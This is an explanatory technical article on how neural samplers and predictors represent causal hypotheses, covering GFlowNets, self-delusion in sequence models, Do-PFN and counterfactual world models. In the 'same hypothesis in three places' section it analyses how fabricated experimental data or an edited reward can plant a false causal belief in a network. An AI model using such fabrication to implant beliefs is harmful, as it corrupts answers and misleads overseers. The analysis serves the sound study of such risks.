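With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to compute the exact posterior and check the network against it. Deleu and colleagues did this for 20 randomly generated cases. The network's probabilities for individual arrows and longer causal paths correlated strongly with the exact ones.

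They also tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. The network sampled several graphs that fit observational data equally well instead of settling on one, which a sampler must do to represent the uncertainty the data leave. But its arrows hardly matched the graph that biologists had inferred. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.541, while six rival methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. In a separate run that included data from experiments on the cells, it scored 0.700, against 0.816 for the exact posterior. The two runs also differed in the amount and preparation of the data, so the experiments may not account for the whole gain.

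In this design the data enter only through the reward, and training builds anything in the reward into the network's weights. The finished network has no input for a dataset, so using new data means training it again. The learned policy, which the survey *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) describes as reusable, can be reused only to draw more graphs from the same posterior.

An input can change from one query to the next. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), Hu, Jain and colleagues finetuned language models to sample hidden explanations, for a purpose similar to the Scientist AI's. In one task, the network is given the beginning and end of a short story and must generate a missing sentence. If a cat is hungry at the start and sleepy at the end, a good middle is that she ate a mouse. The reward for a candidate sentence is the probability that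 the original language model assigns to the complete story. After training on 900 stories, the network produced sentences for 100 new stories that were closer to the real ones than those from a network finetuned in the ordinary way. The network takes each ending as given only for that story.

### Two lights on a panel

In this constructed example, a closed panel has two lights, A and B. Light A is on half the time. B is on with probability 0.9 when A is on and 0.1 when A is off. B is therefore also on half the time, and A is on with probability 0.9 when B is on.

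Either A controls B (A→B) or B controls A (B→A). As with the two rival models of the bank, watching the panel will never show which is right. A diagram with no arrow can be ignored, because after 100 typical observations the data are about 10¹⁶ times less probable under it than under either arrow.

With equal priors, the two remaining diagrams have equal rewards, which we can scale to 1. Each diagram takes one step to build, so its backward probability is 1. Trajectory balance then requires Z = 2 and a forward probability of 0.5 for each arrow, because 2 × 0.5 = 1 × 1.

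If somebody sees that A is on, the probability that B is on is 0.9 under both diagrams. If somebody forces A on by hand, the diagrams disagree:

P(B on | do(A on)) = 0.9 under A→B

P(B on | do(A on)) = 0.5 under B→A

Under B→A, forcing A does not affect B, which is still on half the time. A system that samples the diagrams equally often and averages their answers returns 0.7.

### The same hypothesis in three places

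Let H be the hypothesis that A controls B. Engineers who want answers under H can put it into the network's input, the reward or the data.

A conditional GFlowNet can use the input because its reward depends on something the network receives along with the query. *Diverse Policy Optimization for Structured Action Space* (2023) trains one in which this extra input is the situation an agent faces. In the lights example, the input is either H or blank. When it is blank, both diagrams have a reward of 1. When it is H, the reward for B→A falls to just above zero, since the loss takes a logarithm. Z has to depend on the input too, and is 2 when the input is blank and 1 under H. Once trained, the network draws A→B every time under H, which gives the answer 0.9. When H is withdrawn, it draws each diagram half the time again, and the answer returns to 0.7.

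The engineers could instead lower the reward for B→A permanently and leave out the extra input. This network also answers 0.9, but it draws A→B whatever the question, and nobody can withdraw H by changing the query because the query doesn't contain it. By the working definition, the network believes H, and that belief is false if B in fact controls A.

The remaining option is to leave the reward formula alone and invent data. More passive observations would not favour either diagram, so the fabricator has to invent experiments. Suppose the fabricator adds 100 trials to 100 real observations in the proportions above. In 50 of the trials somebody forces A on, and B comes on 45 times. In the other 50 somebody forces A off, and B never comes on, because the fabricator thought a clean control would look convincing. With the original probabilities, these trials are more than 10²⁰ times as likely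 under A→B as under B→A. A GFlowNet trained on the combined data will draw A→B practically every time, and the resulting answer will be 0.9.

The clean control has a side effect. In the real data, B was on in 5 of the 50 cases where A was off. In the combined data it was on in 5 of 100, so the estimated probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Other answers move with it:

| Question | H in the input | H in the reward | H in the data |
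|---|---|---|---|
| Is B on if someone forces A on, under H? | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same, with H left out of the query | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Is A on if someone forces B on, with H left out? | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Is B on when A is off, with nobody interfering? | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Is A on when B is on, with nobody interfering? | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The restricted reward damages only the answers that depend on the direction of the wiring. The fabricated data also damage answers about ordinary behaviour, which were right before and are unrelated to H. Having B come on 5 times in the fabricated trials with A forced off could have prevented this. But any invented record has to contain details beyond the hypothesis, and the network learns from those as well. A later section discusses the same risk in training language models on fabricated documents.

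Retraining on enough real experiments could eventually correct the network trained on fabricated data, because the invented trials are only a finite amount of evidence. No amount of real data could correct a network whose reward for B→A stays near zero whatever the data. Fabricating data therefore does less lasting harm than editing the reward, though it looks cruder.

### When the hypothesis never changes

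Putting H into the input makes it a supposition only if training rewards the network for using that input. If every training query contains H, the loss depends only on what the network returns when H is present. Its answers to queries without H could change in any way without affecting the loss, so a network that supposes H and a network that believes H are equally good solutions.

A model with two parameters shows what might happen. Let h be 1 if the query contains H and 0 if it doesn't, and let the log-odds of drawing A→B over B→A be

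b + w × h.

The parameter b is the part of the log-odds that applies in every query, and w is the part added when the input h is 1. Suppose the target probability under H is 0.999, or log-odds of about 6.9. A supposer has b = 0 and w = 6.9, while a false believer has b = 6.9 and w = 0. If h is always 1, both match the target.

Ordinary gradient descent would reach neither of them. Since h is always 1, every update changes b and w by the same amount, so if both start at 0, both end at about 3.45. With H removed from the query, the network then draws A→B with probability 0.97 and outputs 0.89, when the right answer is 0.7. Only half of the log-odds have gone into b, but that is enough for nearly full belief. A large network may divide the log-odds unevenly, depending on its starting weights and architecture, and the loss will not correct whatever split results.

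Blank queries do correct it. Their target log-odds is 0, which forces b to 0, so w must supply the whole 6.9.

Varying the hypothesis during training helps, but not enough if every query still includes one. Suppose some training queries contain H, others contain its opposite, and each hypothesis has its own input weight. Gradient descent from zero then ends with b = 0, so the network no longer absorbs H. For a query with no hypothesis, it outputs 0.7, which happens to be right because the two diagrams are equally probable. If earlier evidence had favoured A→B by 4 to 1, the right answer would be 0.82, but the network would still output 0.7. To learn how probable H is, the network needs queries that leave H open.

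It also matters which questions the engineers ask. If they only asked how likely B is to be on when somebody sees A on, the answer would be 0.9 with or without H, so the network could ignore the input however much they varied it.

None of this requires more data about the world. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu propose keeping the world model separate from the network that answers questions, and training that network on questions put to the world model. Engineers who have a reward for every diagram can therefore generate as many blank and varied queries as their computing power allows.

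### A network that learned to use the hypothesis

The closest thing to a test of the two-light example uses a network that is not a GFlowNet. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the effect of an intervention from a dataset, without sampling a graph first. A second input records, for each pair of variables, whether the user knows that one causes the other (directly or indirectly), knows that it doesn't, or doesn't know. They trained the network on 1.6 million datasets generated from random causal models and varied how much of this causal information it received.

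In one test, a variable T had a small effect on another variable, Y, that passive data could not distinguish from an effect of Y on T. Without causal information, the network returned an even mixture of the predictions for the two directions. When Reuter and colleagues specified that T causes Y, its prediction matched the true effect. The lights example requires the same two responses, 0.7 for a blank query and 0.9 under H. The explanation is probably the same too, since the direction of causation varied across training datasets and the "unknown" setting trained the network to predict without being given the direction.

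To test whether handling both cases made the network worse at each, Reuter and colleagues trained one specialist that always received full information and another that never received any. The flexible network did about as well as either. When they gave it wrong causal directions, its errors grew quickly with the share of wrong directions, but much more slowly when they marked the same relations as unknown instead. A network that supposes whatever it receives should behave this way, because a correct answer under a false hypothesis is often wrong about the world.

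The causal information helped only a little overall, though. Reuter and colleagues drew 10,000 causal models from the distribution they used for training and compared forcing a variable to a value with observing it at that value. A statistical test found a difference in only about 13% of the models, so in most of the training examples the network could have done nearly as well without using the hypothesis. The tests also assumed no hidden variables, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

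### Hypotheses that are rare or new in training

A small average loss does not guarantee good answers to every kind of query. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound on how far a GFlowNet's samples can be from the distribution its reward defines:

error ≤ c × √(2 × K × L)

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, taken in both directions and added. L is the average training loss, and c is at most 2 under trajectory balance. K, which measures coverage, is large if training seldom visits the trajectories on which the forward and backward probabilities disagree. It is infinite if training never visits some of them, in which case the bound is true but uninformative.

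The theorem concerns a single reward, but one can apply it to a conditional GFlowNet by treating each hypothesis as a separate reward. It then guarantees nothing about hypotheses absent from training, or about the blank query if every training query contained a hypothesis.

The two lights show that a low average loss still allows large errors on rare queries. Suppose the average loss is 0.0001, and in the worst case all of it comes from blank queries. If these make up 1% of training, their own loss is 0.01. If training visits both diagrams equally often, the network might then draw A→B 55% of the time and answer 0.72, which is close enough to 0.7 for most purposes. If only one query in 10,000 is blank, the loss on blank queries could be as high as 1. The network might then draw A→B 88% of the time and answer 0.85, with the same average loss.

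Experimental results on unseen conditions are mixed. Hu, Jain and colleagues trained a language model on arithmetic problems with three or four numbers, using a calculator that could handle only two at a time. The model solved 95.2% of new problems with three numbers and 75.4% of those with four, but only 40.7% of problems with five, a length it had not met in training. Some of that drop must come from longer problems being harder, since accuracy had already fallen by 20 points between the two familiar lengths. Ordinary finetuning reached only 12.8% on five numbers. So a conditional sampler can apply part of what it has learned to new conditions, but 40.7% accuracy would be little reason to trust its answers under an unfamiliar hypothesis. In *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024) also tested generalization on objects that take longer to build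 than any in training.

Other work tries to improve coverage directly. In *Looking Backward*, He, Chang and colleagues (2024) find that training covers too few of the possible trajectories in GFlowNets that take a goal as input, so they generate additional trajectories backwards. For causal graphs, the equivalent would be to start from a finished graph that contains the supposed arrow and remove arrows one by one. This would train the network on hypotheses it rarely reaches on its own. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) train a second GFlowNet to look for high-reward objects in regions the main one has underexplored. They report that earlier exploration methods tend to waste samples on regions the network already approximates well.

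Some other generative models also depend on varied training. *A Flow Matching Algorithm for Many-Shot Adaptation to Unseen Distributions* (2026) gives conditional models' reliance on diverse training as a main reason for seeking an alternative to them.

### Answers that disagree with one another

Even with varied hypotheses and many blank queries, it may be unclear what probability the network assigns to H. In the two-light example, a tester can leave the input blank and count how often the network draws A→B. With a conditional GFlowNet, the tester can also divide Z under H, the total reward of the diagrams that satisfy H, by Z for a blank input, the total reward of all diagrams. This ratio is the probability of H, which here is 1/2. The two methods must agree at zero loss, but they can differ otherwise because the network learns Z and its forward policy separately.

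The problem is worse for a network that answers questions directly. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.82 when somebody forces A on. This answer should equal 0.5 plus 0.4 times the probability of H, so it implies that H has probability 0.8. Suppose it also gives A a probability of 0.70 when somebody forces B on. This answer should equal 0.9 minus 0.4 times the probability of H, so it implies 0.5. When asked directly for the probability of H, the network might give 0.6. Each answer is plausible, but no single probability for H is consistent with all three, so none of them establishes what the network believes about H. Bengio and Hu expect training to encourage agreement between the answering network and the world model, which is weaker than guaranteeing it.

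A system can avoid some of this incoherence by computing more of its answers outside the network. If a GFlowNet draws one batch of diagrams and ordinary code works out every answer from that batch, all the answers rest on the same probability for H. That probability may be wrong, but a tester can measure it with any question that depends on the wiring. *Do-PFN* (2025) is a network that predicts the effect of an intervention directly from a dataset. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) points out that it does so without any knowledge of the graph. It therefore has no diagrams to inspect and no input for stating H, and a tester has to infer from its answers what it has learned about forcing a variable as opposed to observing it.

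## Networks taught to tell an imposed event from an observed one

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word it writes joins the text from which it predicts the next. The network therefore receives its own words, which it imposed, in the same form as the user's words, which it observed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) works out what goes wrong if the network treats both as evidence. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again at the next question.

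### A prize, a frog and a false belief

Their main example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Let θ be the number of the prize box, A the box that a player opens and O what the player finds. Each value of θ has probability 0.5. An expert who knows θ always opens the prize box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which include A and O but not θ.

The model predicts the expert perfectly well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

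P(θ = 1 | A = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1,

so the model is certain that the expert will find the prize, and it is right.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It samples a box from its own predictions, which amounts to tossing a coin, and opens box 1. If it conditions on this action as it did on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, though the real chance is 0.5. If it had sampled box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to that box instead.

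The mistake lies in the numbers 1 and 0 inside the formula. They are the probabilities that somebody opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't, and they describe a player who knows θ. The model chose without knowing θ, so its probability of opening box 1 was 0.5 in both cases. With these numbers, the action no longer favours either value:

P(θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

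P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

As with any intervention, a correct result depends on having the right causal diagram. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice came first and determined where the prize went, opening box 1 would be valid evidence of the prize's location. The expert's records would look the same under either causal order.

The conditioning model meets much of the working definition of belief, since it assigns a false claim a probability of 1 and uses it in its next prediction. Unlike the false believer in the bank example, it gets the claim from its context, so a fresh context would remove it. But according to the paper, retraining a model on its own output confirms its errors, so a delusion that began in the context would then be in the weights.

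### When evidence cannot correct the delusion

In the box game, the frog would reveal the error at once. Ortega and colleagues also tried a longer game with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model has to imitate this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best.

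The paper shows three games for each way of treating the model's past actions. When the model conditioned on them, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three games. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms early on and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three.

The payouts did not correct it because the model treated its own pulls as stronger evidence. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The missing payout counts against arm 3, multiplying the odds on arm 3 over any other arm by 0.25/0.75, or one third. But a model that reads the pull as an expert's choice also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Together these double the odds, so the model grows more confident in arm 3 each time it pulls arm 3 and gets nothing.

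In one of the printed games, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and received five payouts. Conditioning on the pulls gives odds of about 31 billion to 1 in favor of arm 3 over an arm the model never tried, while treating the same pulls as interventions gives odds of about 20,000 to 1 against arm 3.

The difference disappears if the model can observe the hidden variable, because it then has nothing left to infer about that variable from its own action. The difference is also small if the model can infer a lot about the variable from its observations, and Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion may be negligible in many practical settings. For a language model, the hidden variable is whatever the human writers knew or intended but did not write down, so the size of the effect depends on how much of that can be inferred from the user's text.

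### What the error signal has to contain

These corrections require writing θ into a formula and recalculating. With a trained network, a user can access only inputs and outputs, so training has to build the right treatment of past actions into the weights. Ortega and colleagues propose starting each training game by drawing a value of θ and showing it to the expert but not to the network. The network then learns from two error signals.

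- **Counterfactual signal, for actions.** The network predicts the expert's next action, samples an action of its own from that prediction and plays it. The expert then reveals what it would have done at the same point. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. The game continues from the network's action, and the expert's is thrown away.
- **Factual signal, for observations.** The environment responds to the action that the network really took. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to this response.

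Suppose a player names a box on each of two turns, and both boxes stay shut until the end. In records of the expert's play, a player who names box 1 on the first turn always names it again on the second. A network trained on those records learns to repeat its first choice with probability 1. Under the proposed scheme, a coin toss decides the network's first choice. In half of the games where the network named box 1, the expert says it would name box 2 on the second turn, so the network learns to repeat its first choice with probability 0.5. Both networks minimize the same kind of loss, but they learn different probabilities because the first trains on histories of the expert's choices and the second on histories of its own.

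Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network, trained to the minimum of these losses, treats its past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence. The training data must come from an environment that responds to whatever the network does, including actions the expert would never take. Training also requires an expert that knows the hidden variable and reports, at every step, what it would do in a situation it did not choose.

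Recorded games meet neither requirement. If the network picks box 2 where the record has box 1, the record does not show what would have followed. Switching to another record that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because it probably comes from a game with a different θ. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this defect, since θ influenced the expert's choices in all of them. The 2021 paper left learning from records alone as an open problem and said that solving it would require explicit hypotheses about the hidden variable.

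The scheme also teaches only part of do(), because the network learns to intervene on its own actions but cannot answer as though it had merely observed them. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an event x and its imposed version do(x) as different symbols, and training the network on each combination separately. Three yes-or-no events have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each event can be either observed or imposed. In a conversation, either party might write any given word, so the network would need both kinds of training for every word.

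Networks that behave alike under observation can respond differently to an intervention if they were trained differently. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, compared two agents that look for a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where a sand floor went with a reward on the left and a grass floor with a reward on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position. In mazes that kept A's pairing, both agents went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. When the experimenters placed the reward on the left regardless of the floor, B still went left 99.6% of the time, but A did so only 53.6% of the time. B's training mazes had already broken the link between floor and reward, much as a randomized trial would.

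### A simulator in place of the expert

Do-PFN, the network that predicts the effect of an intervention directly from a dataset, applies the same idea without an expert. A simulator can impose any event and compute what follows. *Do-PFN* describes four steps in each round of training.

1. The simulator draws a random causal model with up to ten variables. Each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, passed through one of three simple functions, with random noise added.
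2. It lets the model run undisturbed to produce a dataset of at least 10 and at most 2,200 records.
3. It takes a new case, sets one yes-or-no variable (the treatment) to a chosen value whatever its causes, and computes the outcome.
4. The network receives the dataset, the features of the new case before the treatment, and the imposed value. It returns a probability distribution for the outcome, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the simulated result.

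Training repeats this over millions of causal models. The network is small, with 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on a single graphics card.

The most informative comparison is between Do-PFN and a control called Dont-PFN, which trained on the same family of simulated systems but learned to predict outcomes when the treatment arose in the ordinary way. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN in six types of test system. In another type, where nothing influences the treatment, standard regression models did about as well as Do-PFN. The theory predicts this, because outcomes in such a system are the same whether the treatment is forced or observed.

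The bank example shows what the choice of target does. If a simulator generates 10,000 banks and leaves them alone, forecasters stay silent about roughly 500 of them, and depositors run on 50 of those. A network with these outcomes as targets learns 0.10. If the simulator silences the forecasters itself for 500 randomly chosen banks, about 88 have a run, and the network learns 0.175. The input could read "no forecast" in both cases. (Do-PFN has a harder task than this, because it has to work out from each dataset which causal model produced it.)

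Do-PFN also performed well against methods that had more information. The researchers gave a standard software package the true causal diagram of each test system and let it fit the details to the same records. On average, Do-PFN predicted the outcomes of interventions better than the package's interventional version. It estimated the effects of treatment about as well as a stronger version that also inferred each case's noise. When a hidden common cause made the effect impossible to determine from the records, Do-PFN's predictions spread out, and its uncertainty estimates matched its errors. The researchers suggest that the network may first infer a causal diagram and then adjust for it, but they leave this for interpretability research to check.

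Still, Do-PFN has learned only half of the distinction, because every query in its training imposes the treatment. Nobody can ask it what to expect when the treatment has merely been observed. The kind of predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe must answer both do-queries and ordinary ones, so it would need both kinds of training target and a mark in each query to show which kind applies. If that mark never varied in training, the network could ignore it, as in the GFlowNet example, where the hypothesis never changed.

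### Systems outside the simulated family

The proof behind Do-PFN concerns its average error over simulated systems and gives no guarantee for others. Real data cannot replace the simulations. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) explain in their survey of these networks, *Causal Foundation Models*, that a real record shows what happened under the treatment a person received, but not what would have happened under another. Experiments provide some of this information, but not for enough combinations of people and treatments to train a network. The training targets therefore come from simulators, and the simulator's assumptions become part of the network's answers.

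Designers disagree about what to assume. CausalPFN, a related network, was trained on systems in which the treatment depends only on recorded features, so no hidden common cause exists. This lets the estimate settle on a single number as the data grow, but nobody can test the assumption from the records. Do-PFN's simulator also produces systems that generate the same records but respond differently to interventions, so its answers can stay uncertain however much data it receives.

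The narrower assumption helps where it holds. The RealCause benchmark combines real datasets with simulated outcomes that depend only on recorded features and the treatment. Do-PFN did very well on its designers' own test systems but poorly on RealCause. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* reports that its estimate of the average effect was typically wrong by 89% of the true effect. On one of the five datasets, its error in predicting how the effect varies with people's features was 6.07, compared with 0.82 for a retrained CausalPFN.

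Some of that error comes from the training target rather than the family of systems. In the same paper, Do-PFN was retrained on the same simulated family to predict each case's outcomes with and without the treatment as a pair, and the typical error in the average effect fell from 89% to 31%. The paired outcomes matter more for individual counterfactuals, which the next section covers. The gain did not extend to CausalPFN, which showed no significant improvement on the benchmark as a whole, and the paper says that networks of this type "do not solve causal inference".

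A network's estimates can be unreliable even when its assumption about hidden causes is correct. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) tested CausalPFN on data simulated from the records of patients who had undergone a procedure that can inflame the pancreas. The data included every common cause, as CausalPFN requires. With 200 patients per dataset, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 76.3% of the time. Intervals from a conventional method, which reweights patients by how likely they were to receive the treatment, contained it 94.9% of the time.

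Treatment actually reduced the probability of pancreatitis by 0.062. A plain comparison of treated and untreated patients missed this effect by 0.059 on average, and CausalPFN missed it by 0.030. The network's estimates were therefore only about halfway between the association and the effect of an intervention.

This complicates any test that relies on a single answer. A network might give a probability of 0.14 for a run on the bank under do(N), which falls between the 0.10 for treating silence as news and the 0.175 for treating it as a ban. The network may have partly misread do(), or it may have understood the question and estimated badly. A tester would need many systems with known answers to tell which. According to Stith and colleagues, nobody has yet published research on what makes a good family of simulated systems for such networks.

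### A hypothesis that nobody has simulated

The comparison between Do-PFN and Dont-PFN supports the fairly strong claim that the training signal can determine whether a network treats an event as imposed or as observed. Both networks receive passive records as input, but the signal that taught Do-PFN to treat events as imposed came from the outcomes of interventions in a simulator. In the scheme of Ortega and colleagues, the signal came from an environment that responded to the network's own actions and from an expert who knew the hidden variable.

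It is less clear how these networks would handle a hypothesis outside this training, such as the predictor's own absence. Do-PFN gives some grounds for optimism, because it had to apply the operation to causal models that were not in its training data. But those models were of familiar types, and each query set one yes-or-no variable in a system whose other behaviour the records described. Those records would usually include cases with and without the treatment, whereas a predictor used throughout the period of its data has no records of the world without it.

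Suppose the predictor has published a forecast about every bank in its data, and 40% of the banks had a run. If forecasts frighten depositors as in the original example, the risk without them would be 0.175. If depositors ignore forecasts and the banks are simply fragile, it would still be 0.40. Both accounts fit the records equally well, so the network's answer is again an average over rival models, which is 0.2875 if the training simulations contain the two kinds of world in equal numbers. The network could model the removal of the forecasts correctly and still return a number that depends on the mix of simulations its designers chose.

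A lottery like the one for Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle would supply real outcomes for the narrower hypothesis that one forecast goes unpublished. Those outcomes would not show what the world would be like if the predictor had never existed, because depositors would still have read its other forecasts and might react to the missing one.

The engineers could train the network on simulated worlds with and without other forecasters, in the hope that it would treat itself as one more forecaster. Do-PFN's success with new causal models is some evidence that this could work, though it would be less likely to work if, as one view holds, every combination of observed and imposed events needs its own training. One could test the idea on a small scale by leaving one kind of intervention, such as removing a forecaster altogether, out of a network's training, and then comparing the network's predictions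 for that intervention with the right answers computed by a simulator.

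## World models trained only on what happened

Do-PFN learned about imposed events from a simulator that could produce them. World models for robots and vehicles often learn instead from recordings, which contain only one action and one outcome for each moment. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) examines whether such a model can predict what a different action would have led to.

The paper's main example is a boat that chooses a heading while an unseen current pushes it off course. A world model trained on many trips receives the boat's position and a heading, and predicts where the boat will be a moment later. It has no information about the current, so the prediction with the smallest expected error is the boat's average next position over all the currents it might meet.

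Before the trip, that average is the right answer to "What happens if the boat heads north?", which is a question about an intervention. Now suppose the boat headed east and drifted further north than the model predicted, and somebody asks where it would have been if it had headed north. This is an individual counterfactual, so the answer has to assume the current that actually pushed the boat, and the observed position is evidence about that current. An ordinary world model doesn't use this evidence and returns the same average as before, which doesn't show whether the skipper chose badly or was unlucky.

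### Identical records, opposite counterfactuals

The paper proves that records of single outcomes cannot settle the individual counterfactual, however many records there are and however large the network is. A small example from the paper contains the main idea. Let U be a hidden number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with a new value for each event. Action a always produces the outcome

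Y(a) = U.

For the alternative action a′, consider two possible worlds:

Y(a′) = U in the first world

Y(a′) = 1 − U in the second world

Each event has only one action, so the records never contain Y(a) and Y(a′) for the same U. In both worlds, the outcomes of each action are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The records therefore look the same, even if an experimenter chooses every action by tossing a coin. But if somebody takes action a and observes 0.9, action a′ would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

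A predictor that considers the two worlds equally likely has to answer 0.5, the same answer it would have given before anyone observed the outcome. In either world, the observation determines the counterfactual exactly, but it doesn't help a predictor that can't tell which world it is in.

A generative model can have the same problem. It draws a random number to stand for the hidden disturbance and turns that number into an outcome. Given an observed outcome, one can run the model backwards to recover the number, then reuse it with a different action, but training does not ensure that the number stands for the same disturbance under both actions. The model might use 0.9 for a strong northward current when the boat heads east, and for a strong southward current when it heads north. It would still produce the right range of outcomes for each heading, so its training loss could be as low as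 possible. Reusing 0.9 with the other heading, however, would reverse the current.

The boat is one case of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) arranges causal questions in three layers: seeing, doing and imagining, the last of which includes individual counterfactuals. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost all causal models, data from one layer can't answer every question at the layers above. In the example of the two lights on a panel, somebody could close the gap between seeing and doing by forcing a light on, but experiments of this kind don't close the gap between doing and imagining.

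In a medical example, Bareinboim and colleagues describe a drug that kills everyone who takes it except people with natural resistance to the disease, who all survive. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. A trial could measure both rates. From the complete list of causal mechanisms, they also calculate that about 2% of the people who went untreated and died would have survived with the drug. No trial could measure this figure, because nobody can bring these patients back and treat them.

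The word "almost" in the theorem allows for exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the simplest exception, a fully deterministic model, in which the results of interventions also determine the counterfactuals. A boat with no unseen current would be an example, since the same heading from the same place would always lead to the same position.

### Adding the observed drift to a new prediction

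Recordings therefore need to be combined with some further assumption about how the disturbance works. *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and a current do. Over a short time h, the state then changes from s to approximately

s + h × (effect of the action) + h × (effect of the disturbance).

If one compares two actions under the same disturbance, the last term cancels. Changing the heading therefore moves the boat by nearly the same amount whatever the current, and an ordinary world model can already estimate that amount. Write μ(a) for its prediction under action a, and y for the outcome observed after a. The estimate for the alternative action a′ is

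y + μ(a′) − μ(a).

The paper calls this residual reuse because it keeps the residual y − μ(a), the part of the outcome that the model did not predict.

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will end up 10 metres east if it heads east and 10 metres north if it heads north. The boat heads east and ends up 12 metres east and 3 metres north. The current must have added 2 metres east and 3 metres north, so on a northward heading the boat would have ended up 2 metres east and 13 metres north. This calculation takes two calls to the network and some arithmetic, with no retraining.

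The cancellation is only approximate, because a different heading takes the boat to a different place, where the current may differ. This leftover effect grows with the square of h. The squared error, as a share of the variation the disturbance causes, also shrinks with the square of h, so halving the duration cuts that share to about a quarter once h is small enough. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case without further information.

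In the example with U, both actions have an average outcome of 0.5, so the formula turns an observed 0.9 into 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.9. This is correct in the first world and wrong in the second. Using the formula means assuming the first world is the real one, which is defensible for a boat because there is a physical reason to expect separate forces.

The assumption fails if the disturbance scales the command. Suppose a cart's motor delivers 80% of the commanded movement on average, but today it is worn and delivers only 50%. A command to go forward 10 metres moves the cart 5 metres, where the model predicted 8, so the residual is 5 − 8 = −3. If the command had been to reverse 10 metres, the cart would have gone back 5 metres. The model alone predicts 8 metres back, and adding the residual changes that to 11. The correction has the wrong sign because a worn motor falls short in whichever direction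 the cart moves.

The paper measures such failures with an interaction ratio, which compares how much the effect of switching actions varies between events with how much the outcome itself varies. The formula is exact when the ratio is 0 and does worse than ignoring the observed outcome when the ratio is above 1. The ratio is 0 in the first U world and 4 in the second. Recordings can sometimes show that the ratio is high, since a disturbance that scales the command spreads the outcomes further apart when commands are larger. But they cannot show that the ratio is low, because in both U worlds the outcomes have the same spread under either action.

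The formula also works only if the choice of action in the recordings carries no hidden information about the disturbance. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it would break this condition. The difference between two predictions would then reflect both the effect of the heading and the effect of the currents in which skippers choose it. The records of the expert who always opened the prize box had the same problem.

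### Results with and without separate forces

The researchers tested the formula in rendered simulators, including a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a task of carrying liquid. A hidden disturbance, such as an error in a motor's target position, affected each movement. Existing image networks, left unchanged, turned each frame into a list of features, and a predictor learned to output the features of the next frame. This setup is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The predictor trained on about 8,000 recorded episodes per simulator, with no counterfactual outcomes. The researchers generated those only for evaluation, by rerunning the simulator from the same state with the same disturbance and a different action.

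The score, R², is the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that a prediction explains. On the four simulators just named, the ordinary predictors scored 38–46% on their own and 86–96% with residual reuse. An "oracle" that had the simulator itself, but neither the disturbance nor the outcome, scored about 50%. The researchers had set the disturbances to account for about half of the variation, and the gain would have been smaller with weaker disturbances.

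Two controls support the paper's explanation. Copying the observed outcome as the answer to every question scored 7–44%, so the networks' predictions contributed to the method's score. Using the observed outcome from an event with a different disturbance lowered the score to between −15% and 6%, so the correction depended on information about the particular event. On an underwater vehicle, the method scored 71–74% with the standard amount of data and 90–94% with sixteen times as much. The additional data contained no counterfactuals, but it improved the network's estimate of the effect of changing the action.

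The highest scores also required a readout, a small network that converts image features into physical quantities such as joint angles. The researchers trained it on frames with known values, and the formula then adds and subtracts the quantities it produces. The formula scored 73–94% on the same four simulators when applied directly to the features. It failed completely on raw pixels, because adding and subtracting images of a boat in different places produces a blurred copy and a dark imprint instead of a boat in a new position.

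The researchers also tested hindsight planning, in which a planner sees one outcome and must choose the command that would have reached a given goal in that event. The simulator replays the event to check the choice. Across five simulators, planners with residual reuse succeeded in 35–69% of events, versus 14–23% for an oracle planner that had the simulator but did not see the outcome. The comparison mostly measures the value of seeing the outcome. An oracle that also knew the disturbance succeeded every time.

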